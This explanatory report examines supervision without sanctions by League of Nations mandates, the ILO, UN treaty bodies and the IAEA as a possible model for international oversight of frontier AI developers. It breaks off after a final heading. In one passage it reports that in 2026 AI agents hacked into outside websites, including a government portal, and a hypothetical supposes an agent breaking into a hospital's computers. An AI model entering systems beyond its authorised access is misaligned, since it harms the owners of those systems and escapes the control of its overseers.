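# Reporting and petitions without sanctions as international oversight of AI developers

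## What supervision without sanctions means and why it is proposed for AI developers

Supervision without sanctions is a form of international oversight in which a body gathers information about how a state or a company behaves, compares it with agreed rules and publishes its conclusions. The body cannot impose penalties such as fines or the suspension of rights. The League of Nations used this approach from the 1920s to oversee how its members administered former German and Ottoman territories. The best-known examples today are the United Nations' human rights treaty bodies, committees of experts that each oversee one treaty; Northeastern University School of Law's *Human Rights Treaty Bodies* counts ten of them. In 2026 a group of governments and the UN Secretary-General called for international oversight of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose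 AI models. A supervisory body without sanctions is one form this oversight could take.

### The basic terms

A *supervisory body* is an international body that examines reports or petitions and publishes conclusions about a state's or a company's conduct. One example is the Committee against Torture, which oversees the UN Convention against Torture. States elect the members of such committees, but the members sit as individual experts and do not represent their governments, according to UN Nepal's page on the treaty bodies. A committee's authority comes from the states themselves, which agree to its monitoring when they ratify the treaty, as the United Nations Development Group explains.

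A *reporting duty* is an obligation, or a public promise, to describe one's own conduct to a supervisory body at set times or after set events. Each party to the torture convention, for example, must report to the convention's committee every four years. At the international level, reporting duties for AI companies so far rest only on promises. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a voluntary OECD framework, launched in February 2025, under which companies publish how their conduct compares with a G7 code for developers of advanced AI.

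A *petition* is a complaint to a supervisory body from someone other than the party under supervision. A detainee who says that the police tortured him can send one to the Committee against Torture if his country has accepted the procedure. According to the broad description in a UN guide from the Atlas of Torture collection, anyone may complain to the expert body that a state has violated the treaty. Other bodies call a petition a communication, a representation or a specific instance.

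A *finding* is the body's published conclusion on a report or petition. Nothing compels the addressee to comply with it. One example is the "concluding observations" that a treaty body issues after reviewing a state's report.

A *sanction* is a penalty that the supervising body itself can impose or order, such as a fine, a suspension of rights or a trade measure. For example, the European Commission imposes a sanction when it fines a company for breaking the EU's AI Act. Bad publicity after a critical finding doesn't count as a sanction, even if it harms the company.

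### Publishing, referring and fining

Treaty bodies are at the weak end of the range. According to a United Nations fact sheet (2018), they monitor how states carry out a treaty and recommend further action. If a government ignores a recommendation, the treaty body will probably repeat it at the next review and can do little more.

Many of the public institutes that test AI models also lack enforcement powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that this is true of every named safety or evaluation institute in its sample, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and those of Japan, Korea and Singapore. These are national institutes, so they are not supervisory bodies in the sense used here. Unlike a treaty body, which mostly reads what others send it, they can also run their own tests on a model. A body's power to gather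 information is separate from its power to punish.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does a great deal of supervision but has only a little power to impose sanctions. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons, a system called safeguards. In 2025 they spent more than 14,000 days in the field, and the Agency drew conclusions about 179 states, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

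Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any breach they find to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board calls on the offending state to remedy the breach immediately, and must also report it to all members of the Agency, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. Such cases are rare. VCDNP (2022), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, counted six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

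If the state still does nothing, the Board may cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for materials and equipment back. The conference of all members can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. So the IAEA technically has sanctions, but they hurt only a state that wants the Agency's help or values its vote, and a government set on building a bomb may care about neither. Heavier penalties, such as an embargo, are left to the Security Council.

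Iran's referral to the Council gave the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, a public forum in which to press Iran for access, and perhaps not much else. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, but it needed a second resolution to report the breach to the Council. It passed that resolution almost fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters). IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) lists the documents the Board sent: the new resolution, two earlier ones and the Director General's latest report. The Council took the matter up on 27 October. Russia and China voted against adopting the agenda and lost by 11 votes to 2, since the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Any of the five permanent members could veto sanctions, which is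 why Murphy had judged concrete action against Iran unlikely.

This matters for AI because the IAEA is the model people often propose for overseeing it. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, compared the institution he was proposing to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The literature review *International AI Institutions* found some sort of "IAEA for AI" in a significant part of the writing on the subject. But most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, which both hold a veto in the Security Council. If an IAEA for AI referred a case against an American or Chinese developer to the Council, the company's own government could block any penalty. Unless it referred such cases somewhere else, an IAEA for AI would in practice only inspect and publish.

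A regulator that can fine starts from much the same paperwork as a treaty body. Under the EU's AI Act, the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists four further channels by which outsiders can supply information:

- alerts from a scientific panel
- reports from whistleblowers, whom EU law protects
- complaints from citizens to the authorities that police the market
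- complaints to the EU's AI Office from firms that build on someone else's model

The two kinds of complaint closely resemble petitions, except that the authorities can then open their own investigations and the Commission can impose a fine, but is not required to. After a serious incident with a high-risk AI system, the Act directs the authority to respond, for instance with a recall, but for the most powerful models it leaves the comparable step to the Commission's discretion.

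### States are supervised, companies act

Treaty bodies can usually assume that the party that reports to them also controls the conduct at issue. A state that reports on torture by its police, for example, is reporting on its own officers. This assumption fails for frontier AI because a few companies train the models, and the governments that might report on these companies may know less about what happens inside than the companies' engineers do. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in November 2026 that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

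International law has been slow to follow that shift. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) gives the example of UNESCO's recommendation on AI. Like most international law, the recommendation addresses governments. It also gives technology companies ethical guidance, but it is not legally binding, even on governments.

A supervisory body for AI could therefore take its reports from a company's home state, meaning the country where it is based and whose law governs it, or from the company itself. Suppose an AI agent run by a Californian developer breaks into the computers of a hospital in Portugal. If the home state reports, the US government describes the incident to the body, the hospital petitions against the United States for failing to control the company, and the body sends its finding to the US government. If the company reports, it describes the incident itself, and the petition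 and finding both name the company.

Reporting by the home state fits the treaties that already exist, and a government can do things that no committee can, such as pass a law or seize documents. Nuclear safeguards work like this: the IAEA makes its agreements with the state even where a private utility owns the reactor. *International AI Institutions* describes a proposal by Trager and others for an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave the companies to national regulators, partly to keep industrial secrets from spreading. (That plan does include a penalty, since trade barriers would go up against jurisdictions without a certificate.)

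The problem is that few states are home to frontier AI developers. The Committee against Torture could lose any one government and still have more than 150 others to review, but a body for frontier AI that lost the United States would lose much of what it was set up to oversee.

Reporting by the company avoids that problem because no government has to ratify anything first. The company also often learns of an incident before any official does. But no treaty binds it, it chooses what to report, and a finding that calls for a new law would go to someone who cannot pass one. It can also stop reporting at any time unless a government requires it to continue. The two routes can be combined. In a proposal by Ho and others, described in the same review, an international organisation could draw on self-reporting, monitoring within jurisdictions, and the detection and inspection of large data centres.

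### Why the question is live in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online with little human direction, entered outside systems without authorisation. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* says that agents of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and mentions similar reports from other laboratories. Finland and Norway launched a call for control of frontier models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to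 manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Four days earlier, President Trump had told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, as Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reported.

American opposition to binding rules largely explains why anyone would settle for a body without sanctions. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said in July that binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said of Guterres's framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". But in September Washington agreed with Beijing to set up a channel for urgent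 messages about AI incidents. A government that will exchange information but accept no binding rules might tolerate a reporting body, though Trump did not promise this in Shenzhen.

In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He argues that the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and the existing laws against hacking, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the recklessness. He may well be right that penalties would work faster. But his remedy needs authorities willing to go after some of the most valuable companies in the world, and it gives no say to the many countries that have neither a frontier developer nor a market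 large enough to put pressure on one.

For those countries in particular, the value of bodies that can only ask, examine and publish depends on how they work from the arrival of a report or petition to the publication of a finding, whether they change what states and companies do, and when those under supervision withdraw.

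## The League of Nations mandates: annual reports and petitions in one procedure

The League of Nations supervised the former German and Ottoman territories through annual reports and petitions, with no penalties to enforce either. The Allies had occupied these territories in the First World War. Article 22 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, let them keep the territories only as "mandatory powers", which governed on the League's behalf and had to report to it every year. For example, Britain held Palestine and Tanganyika, France held Syria, South Africa held South West Africa (now Namibia) and New Zealand held Western Samoa.

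Before the mandates, colonial powers had promised in the General Act of Berlin of 1885 to look after the welfare of Africans, but they appointed nobody to check that they did, as the League of Nations' *The Mandates System* (1945) points out. That study covers procedure in detail and presents the League favorably; its author worked in the League's mandates section.

### A commission that could only advise

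The Permanent Mandates Commission, which had nine members at first and ten from 1927, did the checking. The League Council, the smaller of the League's two assemblies of governments, chose the members for their personal competence. Most had to come from countries without mandates, and none could hold a post that made them directly dependent on a government. This kept out serving officials but not people who had spent their careers running colonies. A former member could also represent a government before the Commission. *New Zealand, the League of Nations, and the Mandate over Western Samoa* (Hassall, 2016) places William Ormsby-Gore on the Commission as its British member in August 1922. A year later he returned as a British minister to answer its questions.

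The Commission advised the Council, but it could not give orders, address recommendations directly to a mandatory power, or visit the territories. When the executive committee of the Palestine Arab Congress sent a petition in 1925, the Commission's Spanish member found the British explanations inadequate and proposed going to Palestine. The Swiss member said that his own trip there had entirely changed his point of view, but he feared that a formal visit would cause an explosion of feeling. The British member said that no mandatory power could accept being treated as a defendant.

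The Commission then told the Council that it doubted it could judge so complex a matter from documents alone. The Council's rapporteur replied that the Council would ask only for the best judgment the Commission could form from the information it had. The Council occasionally sent its own commissions to mandated territories, for instance over the Wailing Wall in 1930, but mostly to settle disputes between two parties and hardly ever to check how a mandatory power governed.

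### The report on Tanganyika for 1922

The Commission drafted the first questionnaires for the annual reports in 1921 so that governments would cover the same subjects in the same order, from slavery and labour to schools and public finance. A new version in 1926 asked each government how much it raised by taxing the inhabitants and how much it spent on their welfare. A reader in Geneva could then compare the two figures without knowing anything else about the territory.

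Britain's report on Tanganyika for 1922 arrived in Geneva on 10 July 1923, in 29 copies. The League of Nations' *Report on the Work of the Third Session of the Commission* (1923) records that the members, who had divided the questionnaire's subjects among themselves, discussed Britain's report in private on 24 July. On 1 August they questioned Ormsby-Gore, Britain's "accredited representative". He promised more detail on the territory's finances and said that Britain was ready to move the Ruanda border, which the Commission had criticised the year before.

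After the representative withdrew, the Commission would write its observations. It welcomed a law abolishing slavery in Tanganyika and called for rules on child labour and on how plantations recruited workers. It also asked why a population made up almost entirely of farmers had to import maize and rice from India. Two of the three British reports that year had been letters from a governor to his minister in London, so the Commission asked Britain to address future reports to the League Council, to make clear that the government took responsibility for them.

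Britain could attach comments to the observations before they went to the Council. The Council usually agreed with the Commission and forwarded the observations to the government with a request to act on them. The League quickly published the report, the observations, the comments and the minutes of the questioning. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Third Session* (1923), for example, are dated 24 August, two weeks after the session ended. By 1939 the minutes of all the sessions ran to about 8,000 pages, and the mandatory powers passed them on to their officials in the territories.

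Some of this oversight had results. Britain and Belgium agreed to transfer the Kissaka district from Tanganyika to Ruanda-Urundi, which Belgium governed, and the Council recorded the agreement on 31 August 1923. In 1924 the Commission hoped for more spending on public health in Tanganyika, and in 1927 it noted a considerable increase. Health spending might have risen anyway. The transfer is stronger evidence of the Commission's influence, because Britain gave up land after the Commission had told the Council that the old border harmed the inhabitants.

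The reports were often out of date by the time the Commission discussed them. On 3 August 1923 it examined New Zealand's report on Western Samoa for a year that had ended sixteen months earlier, because the newer report had come too late.

### How a petition reached Geneva

The Council adopted rules for petitions on 31 January 1923. People living in a mandated territory had to send their petitions through the mandatory power, which could add comments before passing them on. Under the same rule, the Portuguese hospital imagined earlier would have to send its complaint about a Californian developer through the US government or the developer itself.

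Anyone outside the territory could write to the Commission's Chairman. He set aside what was obviously trivial and sent the rest to the mandatory power for its observations. Whichever way a petition came, it was inadmissible if, among other things:

- it made a complaint that was incompatible with the Covenant or the mandate
- it was anonymous
- it repeated a recent petition and added nothing important
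- it raised a dispute that the courts could decide, or appealed against a proper court's ruling

As written, the first condition shut out anyone who objected to the mandate itself. The Commission could recommend a conclusion to the Council on petitions that got through, but it was reluctant to address large political questions. When Palestinian petitioners demanded an elected body, Britain declined to comment because it had already covered self-government in its annual report. William Rappard, the Swiss member, advised that only the mandatory power could decide on a form of government, according to JTA's *Find Arab Demand for Parliamentary Government Against Mandate*.

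Petitions sent through the mandatory power did not always arrive. In June 1927 the Chairman, the Marquis Theodoli, said that some were not being allowed to reach Geneva. That December the British government admitted that the authorities in one of its territories had declined to forward a petition (Hansard 1927).

The Commission also didn't hear petitioners in person. In 1926 it told the Council that it sometimes couldn't tell whether a petition was well founded, and that hearing the petitioners might be indispensable in such cases. The Council asked the mandatory powers, who all objected that hearings would turn the Commission into a court, weaken the powers' authority and encourage troublemakers. The Council agreed, but individual members of the Commission could still meet petitioners privately.

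### The Bondelswarts affair

The Commission's first serious test came from South West Africa, before the petition rules existed. The Bondelswarts, a Nama people in the south of the territory, had complained for years about lost land, a tax on dogs and rules on branding cattle. In May 1922 they refused to hand over Abraham Morris, who had once led guerrillas against the Germans. Gysbert Hofmeyr, the South African administrator, personally led about 400 men against them with machine guns, cannon and aeroplanes. *High Treason* (Gordon, 2022) reports that Hofmeyr's force killed more than 115 men, women and children and lost two of its own. The figures in the University of Central Arkansas' *South Africa/Namibia (1920-1990)* add up to about 170 Bondelswarts dead. On 20 September 1922 the League called on the Commission to investigate.

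South Africa sent the report of its own commission of inquiry, most of whose members had criticised the administration. It also sent Major Herbst, the territory's secretary, who had been deeply involved in the suppression of the Bondelswarts. Herbst dismissed his own government's report as biased and unreliable. When the Mandates Commission's members asked him who had fired first, he evaded the question. They didn't press him, and nobody in the room could speak for the Bondelswarts. Gordon's *Performing South-west African Expertise in Geneva* examines how the South Africans based their claim to expertise on 250 years of contact with the African population of South Africa, though they had only recently taken over South West Africa.

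Better evidence was available from a trial in South West Africa. In June 1923, weeks before Herbst appeared, a judge there had tried the Bondelswarts' leader, Jacobus Christian, for high treason. A Catholic priest who had lived in the reserve told the court under oath about people who could not pay the dog tax because they had no money. The judge found no proof of a conspiracy and sentenced Christian to five years for bearing arms. Gordon finds that the debates in Geneva ignored the trial.

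Even so, the Commission blamed the rebellion on the dog tax, the vagrancy law and the branding rules, said that Hofmeyr could have prevented it by acting in time, and called the repression excessively severe. It also criticised him for commanding the troops in person, since this left the Bondelswarts with no impartial authority to appeal to. After reading a draft, Herbst asked to appear again to plead for gentler treatment of his chief. Sir Edgar Walton, the South African representative, then attacked the Commission's finding in writing and predicted that it would only make the inhabitants harder to manage.

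The resolution the Council passed on 13 December 1923 was much milder on causes than the Commission's account. The Council blamed harsh German rule and the unsettling sight of two white armies at war, and deplored a lack of comprehension "on both sides".

There is little sign that the Bondelswarts gained anything. Herbst had told the Commission that they needed hardly any aid and that the men should go out and look for work. An American law journal's comment, *Status of the Inhabitants of Mandated Territory*, cites the minutes on how little had been done to put things right. Herbst also claimed that the Bondelswarts had the best land in that part of the country, but when Denys Reitz, a friend of former prime minister Jan Smuts, visited Warmbad, the nearby district centre, in 1925, he wondered how human beings could live in so barren a place.

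### The Samoan petitions

In November 1926 Sir James Parr, New Zealand's representative, told the Commission that the past year in Western Samoa had been "a most successful one from every point of view". Unrest there that year and the next was serious enough for New Zealand to appoint a royal commission. The annual report had not prepared the Commission for the unrest.

Several petitions followed. The largest was signed by 7,982 of about 8,500 adult male taxpayers, or 94 per cent, according to O. F. Nelson's commentary *Samoa at Geneva*. Nelson represented the signatories, and the administration had deported him for five years. A cable in the Evening Post's *Samoan Petition* (1928) shows that the League received the petition from the New Zealand government, as the procedure required, on or shortly before 25 May 1928. Nelson sent a separate petition about his deportation, and the Anti-Slavery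 and Aborigines' Protection Society sent one from London.

Newton Rowe, a critic of the administration who also lived in London, sent a fourth petition. He explains in *Samoa Under the Sailing Gods* that he filled it with particular scandals because he expected a royal commission and wanted to oblige it to investigate them. This was a shrewd way to use a petition, since the body that received it couldn't investigate much itself.

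Nelson went to Geneva and handed every member of the Commission a written reply to Parr's earlier statements. The Commission refused to hear him or let him into the room, but it did hear Sir George Richardson, the former administrator whose conduct the petitions were about.

The Commission concluded that the petitioners had substantiated no charge of any importance. It said it could not too strongly condemn Nelson and his associates, whom it accused of misleading an impressionable people out of personal ambition. It criticized the other side only mildly, saying that Richardson had perhaps lacked psychological insight and that the New Zealand government had been uncertain in its attitude. It also said that Richardson had not had enough means to enforce the law, and it was pleased to hear that his successor did. Almost every taxpayer in the territory had signed a complaint, if Nelson's count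 is right, and the Commission responded by calling for firmer government.

The Commission reached opposing findings in the two cases, but in both it relied heavily on an inquiry that the mandatory power had held into itself. It criticised the South African inquiry as incomplete, yet largely shared its view of the mistrust between black and white people in the territory. On Samoa, it said that the royal commission's report had greatly helped it form its judgment. Since the Commission could neither visit the territories nor hear petitioners, it probably had little other evidence.

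### Publicity or better government

The historian Susan Pedersen argues in *The Guardians* (2015) that the system mattered chiefly for the publicity and argument it created. In an interview with Shenk, in *Booked*, she said that the Allies had wanted supervision to show the world how well they governed, but that when people in South West Africa, Syria and Western Samoa rose up, the League had to investigate and their grievances became known around the world. This turned a system meant to stabilise the empires into a way to challenge them. Times Higher Education's review of the book summarises her view that petitions rarely won redress but drew attention, mobilised emigrants and occasionally changed what a mandatory power was able or willing to do.

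Much of the record fits this. The admission about the blocked petition came in reply to a parliamentary question that cited the Commission's published minutes. The Commission also drew attention to South Africa's use of the word "sovereignty" to describe its position in South West Africa. The Council then unanimously agreed that a mandatory power did not have sovereignty in the traditional sense, as the British foreign secretary confirmed in Hansard (1930). This changed nothing in the territory at the time, but it denied South Africa the legal claim it wanted most.

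Hassall, who worked from the League's archive, takes a more favorable view of the system as a check on government. He finds that the Commission examined every side of New Zealand's rule in Samoa, and that New Zealand "seems to have become increasingly diligent" as a result. But his evidence is mostly about the reporting, and a government can improve its reports without governing better. The Commission praised the New Zealand report for 1923–24 as one of the best it had seen, but in 1926 Commission member Lord Lugard was still waiting for a set of Samoa's laws after more than a year. In 1927 the prime minister, Gordon Coates, publicly laughed at the questionnaire, and the Chairman raised this with Parr.

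The League of Nations' own study offers stronger evidence for Hassall's side, even allowing for its author's loyalties. In 1934 the Commission objected to a French decree in Togoland and the Cameroons that seemed to breach equal trading rights, and by the next year France had repealed it. Mlle Dannevig, a member of the Commission, twice asked about child marriage in Palestine, where Ottoman law let girls marry at nine. The High Commissioner heard of her first question soon after he arrived and consulted the religious communities. By 1934 the minimum age for girls was 14.

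These improvements were real but small. They demanded little of the government concerned and did not limit its authority. When people challenged that authority, as in Samoa, the Commission gave them nothing. *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face*, a review in The Nation, goes further than Pedersen and argues that the system could not have worked, because rulers and ruled had opposed interests whoever supervised them. That is true of the large questions, but too sweeping for smaller reforms, such as the one in Palestine that barred parents from marrying off a daughter at ten. Pedersen's account seems right for the big conflicts. Hassall and the League's study usefully correct it on matters where the government had no strong reason to refuse.

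### What the Trusteeship Council changed

After the Second World War the United Nations replaced the Commission with the Trusteeship Council. Hassall notes that the UN Charter committed governments to work towards self-determination, which the Covenant had not done. Article 87 of the Charter also provided for petitions, and for periodic visits at times agreed with the government in charge. The Council's rules let petitioners write directly to the United Nations and ask to be heard in person.

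The UN Trusteeship Council, which replaced the League's Permanent Mandates Commission, also could not impose penalties. Its members were governments, half of which administered trust territories themselves, whereas the Commission's members had been independent experts. South Africa refused to place South West Africa under the trusteeship system.

The effects of the hearings and visits are hard to separate from those of decolonisation. Most trust territories became independent, but so did most colonies that no council had visited. The Nation's reviewer observes that by the 1960s independent statehood had become the only goal for former colonies. The hearings and visits may have hastened independence in some places, but independence alone does not prove that they did.

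## How periodic reporting by states works

Today's reporting systems still follow the same steps as the Mandates Commission, but the examiners now also hear from people the government did not choose. The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives unions and employers the right to comment, and the UN human rights treaty bodies accept reports from private groups. The Universal Periodic Review also uses such reports, but other governments do the judging.

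### Labour standards

Governments, employers' organisations and trade unions all vote in the ILO, which was founded in 1919. Article 22 of its constitution requires a state that ratifies a convention, such as the one on forced labour, to report every year on how it applies the convention in law and in practice. As members and conventions multiplied, annual reporting became unmanageable, so the ILO's Governing Body lengthened the interval to three years for the most important conventions and six for most others. In 2026 there was no regular round. According to *The Future of Reporting*, a presentation from the ILO's training centre (ITCILO), governments owed only first reports and reports that an ILO body had specifically requested.

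Under Article 23, a government must send copies of its reports to the main unions and employers' organisations in the country, which may send their own comments to the ILO. A labour ministry that claims its inspectors visit every mine therefore knows that the miners' union will read the claim. Under the League's petition rule, the government instead commented on what the inhabitants wrote. An AI body could easily adopt the ILO's rule by making developers show their reports to their own staff, who would know whether the account of safety testing was true.

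The reports and comments go to the Committee of Experts, a group of about twenty independent lawyers who meet once a year and work mainly from documents. When they need more information or have a minor doubt, they write to the government in a "direct request". They raise serious or persistent problems in the "observations" in their annual report. The 2026 report has observations on Nepal's application of several labour standards, including the right to organise (Diplomat Nepal, *ILO calls for continued alignment of Nepal’s labour laws with international standards*, 2026).

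Governments can be called to answer in person at the International Labour Conference, which meets every June. A conference committee of governments, employers and workers discusses the experts' report. The experts make hundreds of observations a year, and the employers and workers negotiate a list of usually about 24 cases, so being listed in itself singles a government out. In 2012 they failed to agree on a list because the employers disagreed with the experts about the right to strike. A listed government sends a representative to answer questions in front of the committee, which often includes unions from its own country. The committee then adopts conclusions, which may ask the government to amend a law, accept a visiting mission or report again early.

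The ILO can go further than publicity, though it rarely does. After a formal complaint, it can set up a commission of inquiry. If the state ignores the commission's recommendations, Article 33 of the constitution lets the Governing Body propose any action it considers "wise and expedient" to secure compliance. The Conference first used Article 33 in 2000, over forced labour in Myanmar. It asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with the country so that they would not help the forced labour continue. It used the article again on Belarus in 2023 and on Myanmar in 2025.

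Article 33 is a limited exception to the absence of sanctions, because any economic pressure on Myanmar had to come from members who chose to apply it. It also has little to do with periodic reporting. A government that files an evasive report on its mines faces more questions from the experts and perhaps an uncomfortable discussion at the June conference.

### The treaty bodies

The Human Rights Committee oversees the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which had 175 parties in March 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). Traditionally, a state sent the Committee a report, received a list of questions called a "list of issues", answered it in writing and then sent a delegation to Geneva. Under the newer simplified reporting procedure, the Committee sends its questions first, and the state's answers serve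 as the report. The Committee now mostly uses this procedure. At its mid-2025 and March 2026 sessions, it adopted fourteen lists for states that had not yet written their reports and one, for Rwanda, on a report it had already received.

The Committee's members don't have to rely on the state's account alone. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) submit "alternative" reports and brief the members in private, and national human rights institutions and UN agencies also contribute. A member can learn from these sources which prison to ask about, for example. Taking part can expose human rights defenders to reprisals, a risk that members raised repeatedly at the Committee's mid-2025 session, according to the CCPR Centre's *Overview of the 144th session of the Human Rights Committee* (2025).

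The public dialogue with the delegation usually takes two three-hour meetings. The Committee then writes its concluding observations, in which it notes improvements, sets out its concerns and makes recommendations. In March 2026 it adopted concluding observations for Andorra, Canada, Chad, Moldova and Slovakia.

The Committee also asks the state to reply to a few urgent recommendations before its next full report. It grades the replies from A, for a largely satisfactory answer, to E, for measures that go against the recommendation. It publishes the grades, but even an E has no formal consequence. Botswana, Cambodia and Ukraine went through this follow-up in March 2026.

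### Governments reviewing governments

The Universal Periodic Review covers every member of the UN, whatever treaties it has ratified. The Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected governments, runs it in cycles of about five years, and the current cycle ends in 2027. The reviewers work from a report by the government under review, a compilation of UN information that includes the treaty bodies' findings, and a summary of submissions from civil society and national human rights institutions. *Fortify accountability fulcrums like UPR to deliver on gender equality* (Shukla, 2026) includes a plain account of these steps by a speaker named Kamowa.

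The review lasts three and a half hours. Any UN member may speak, and so many do that each often gets only about a minute. Three governments, known as the "troika", help compile the recommendations. For Latvia's review in May 2026, they were the Dominican Republic, France and Pakistan (Yassin 2026, *Reform or reversal?*).

The state under review then says which recommendations it "supports" and which it "notes", which means it declines them. Guyana received 206 recommendations and, after months of consultation in its cabinet and elsewhere, supported 146, according to the Guyana Chronicle's *Guyana’s 4th Universal Periodic Review formally adopted at UN Human Rights Council*. Over a whole session, thirteen states received 2,967 recommendations, or about 228 each, and accepted 2,353, or 79 per cent, according to *The UPR Adoptions at the 61st Session of the HRC* (2026) by UPR Info, an NGO that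 follows the review. The Council had postponed the review of the United States, which had stopped cooperating, to November 2026.

The acceptance rate of 79 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the state chooses what to accept and many recommendations only ask it to continue or strengthen what it already does. The Council adopts the outcome three or four months after the review and allots 60 minutes to each state. Magazzeni (2026), in *Human Rights Council (HRC) at 20*, calls these adoptions "quite formalistic" because speakers mostly discuss which recommendations the state has supported. Magazzeni, who is president of UPR Info's board, would rather they used the hour to discuss how the state will carry out the recommendations and what help it needs.

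### Guantánamo before experts and before governments

The American detention camp at Guantánamo Bay came up in both kinds of review within fourteen months. In its concluding observations of March 2014, the Human Rights Committee regretted that the United States had set no timetable for closing the camp, and cited the relevant articles of the Covenant. It asked the government to speed up the transfer of detainees already cleared to leave, try or release the others, end detention without charge, and use ordinary criminal courts instead of military commissions.

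In the Universal Periodic Review of May 2015, France recommended that the United States close the Guantánamo Bay camp as soon as possible and stop holding "enemy combatants" indefinitely.

An official in Washington could have drawn up a work plan from the Committee's text, and a defence lawyer could have used it in an argument about the Covenant. France's sentence was much less useful for either purpose, but it came publicly from an ally, and the United States had to state its position on it. States do not formally accept or reject concluding observations one by one, so they can more easily leave them unanswered until the next review.

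Governments can also raise whatever is politically urgent, whereas a committee has to work within its own treaty. The Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, dominated Latvia's review. Latvia's parliament had voted in October 2025 to leave it, and the president had sent the law back to be reconsidered. No UN committee supervises that convention, but any government could press Latvia to stay in it.

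The drawback of this freedom is that governments may go easy on their allies and may know little about the subject. Both problems would remain in a peer review of how states control their AI developers. Most foreign ministries have a basic understanding of prisons, but few employ anyone who could judge a safety test on an AI model.

### Late reports and long queues

States often report late or not at all. At the end of 2023, 143 of the 197 states that had joined at least one of the human rights treaties owed a total of 483 overdue reports, according to the International Service for Human Rights, an NGO (ISHR, 2024). The committees that review the reports were also behind, with 493 awaiting review in May 2024. A UN list shows that Uganda's report to the racial discrimination committee, due in 2005, arrived in 2025. Afghanistan sent the same committee a report in 2019 that had been due in 1986.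 The committee had still not examined it by February 2025, according to the UN (2025).

Then the UN ran short of cash. Its members ended 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget, and by April 2026 the United States owed $2.04 billion of the $2.80 billion then unpaid, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026). The United States paid $725 million in September 2026 but still owed $1.31 billion. An AI body funded from the same budget would depend heavily on the United States, the home state of several of the companies it would oversee.

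In 2025 the Committee against Torture cancelled a session for lack of cash for the first time, which postponed six country reviews and the consideration of 30 complaints. The Human Rights Committee did not hold its autumn session. ISHR's *UN financial crisis* (2026) reports both cases and a backlog of 332 reports across the treaty bodies in January 2026. More than 30 parties to the disability convention had not yet had their first review.

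In June 2026 the secretariat told the committees' chairs that the committees had lost 40 per cent of their meetings in 2025 and would lose 43 per cent in 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the UN's *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026). The UN's human rights chief had earlier put the loss of meeting time in 2025 at 30 per cent. The committees expected to complete about 86 reviews in 2026. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear a backlog of 332 reports, even if no new ones arrived. If a report on a frontier AI model waited that long, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before the review.

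The backlog was smaller in January 2026 than in May 2024. If the two counts are comparable, this is probably because states are sending fewer reports. The secretariat told the chairs that the number arriving each year had fallen sharply since 2019, which it found understandable because a government has little reason to hurry with a report that nobody will review for four or five years. The racial discrimination committee said in 2025 that too few states were reporting on time for it to plan its dialogues for 2026 and 2027 (UN Geneva, 2025).

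The General Assembly's funding formula gives each committee meeting time based on how many reports it received over the previous four years. When states stop reporting, the committee therefore gets less time to follow up on the missing reports.

The cuts have also reduced the committees' access to independent sources. Since January 2024, NGOs have been unable to brief the committees by video during formal sessions, and the UN often confirms session dates too late for people to get visas. In ISHR's *At a Crossroads* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and others report that 111 organisations briefed the Committee against Torture in 2023 but only 65 did in 2025. At the Human Rights Committee, participation fell from 220 people in 2024 to 94 in 2025. Some of that fall must come from the cancelled sessions, but experts who hear from fewer outsiders must still rely more on the government's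 account, the same problem the Mandates Commission had with Samoa.

The women's rights convention requires states to report at least every four years. IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Beyond the UN's walls* points out that when a review is delayed, the local NGOs that do take part have to document laws and policies over a longer period in their own reports.

A report that arrives on time may not help much either. A government can describe its constitution and criminal code at length and leave out what its police do in practice. It has then formally met its reporting duty, but the committee has to spend its six hours with the delegation trying to find out what the report should have explained.

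### Asking first, fixing dates and going ahead without a report

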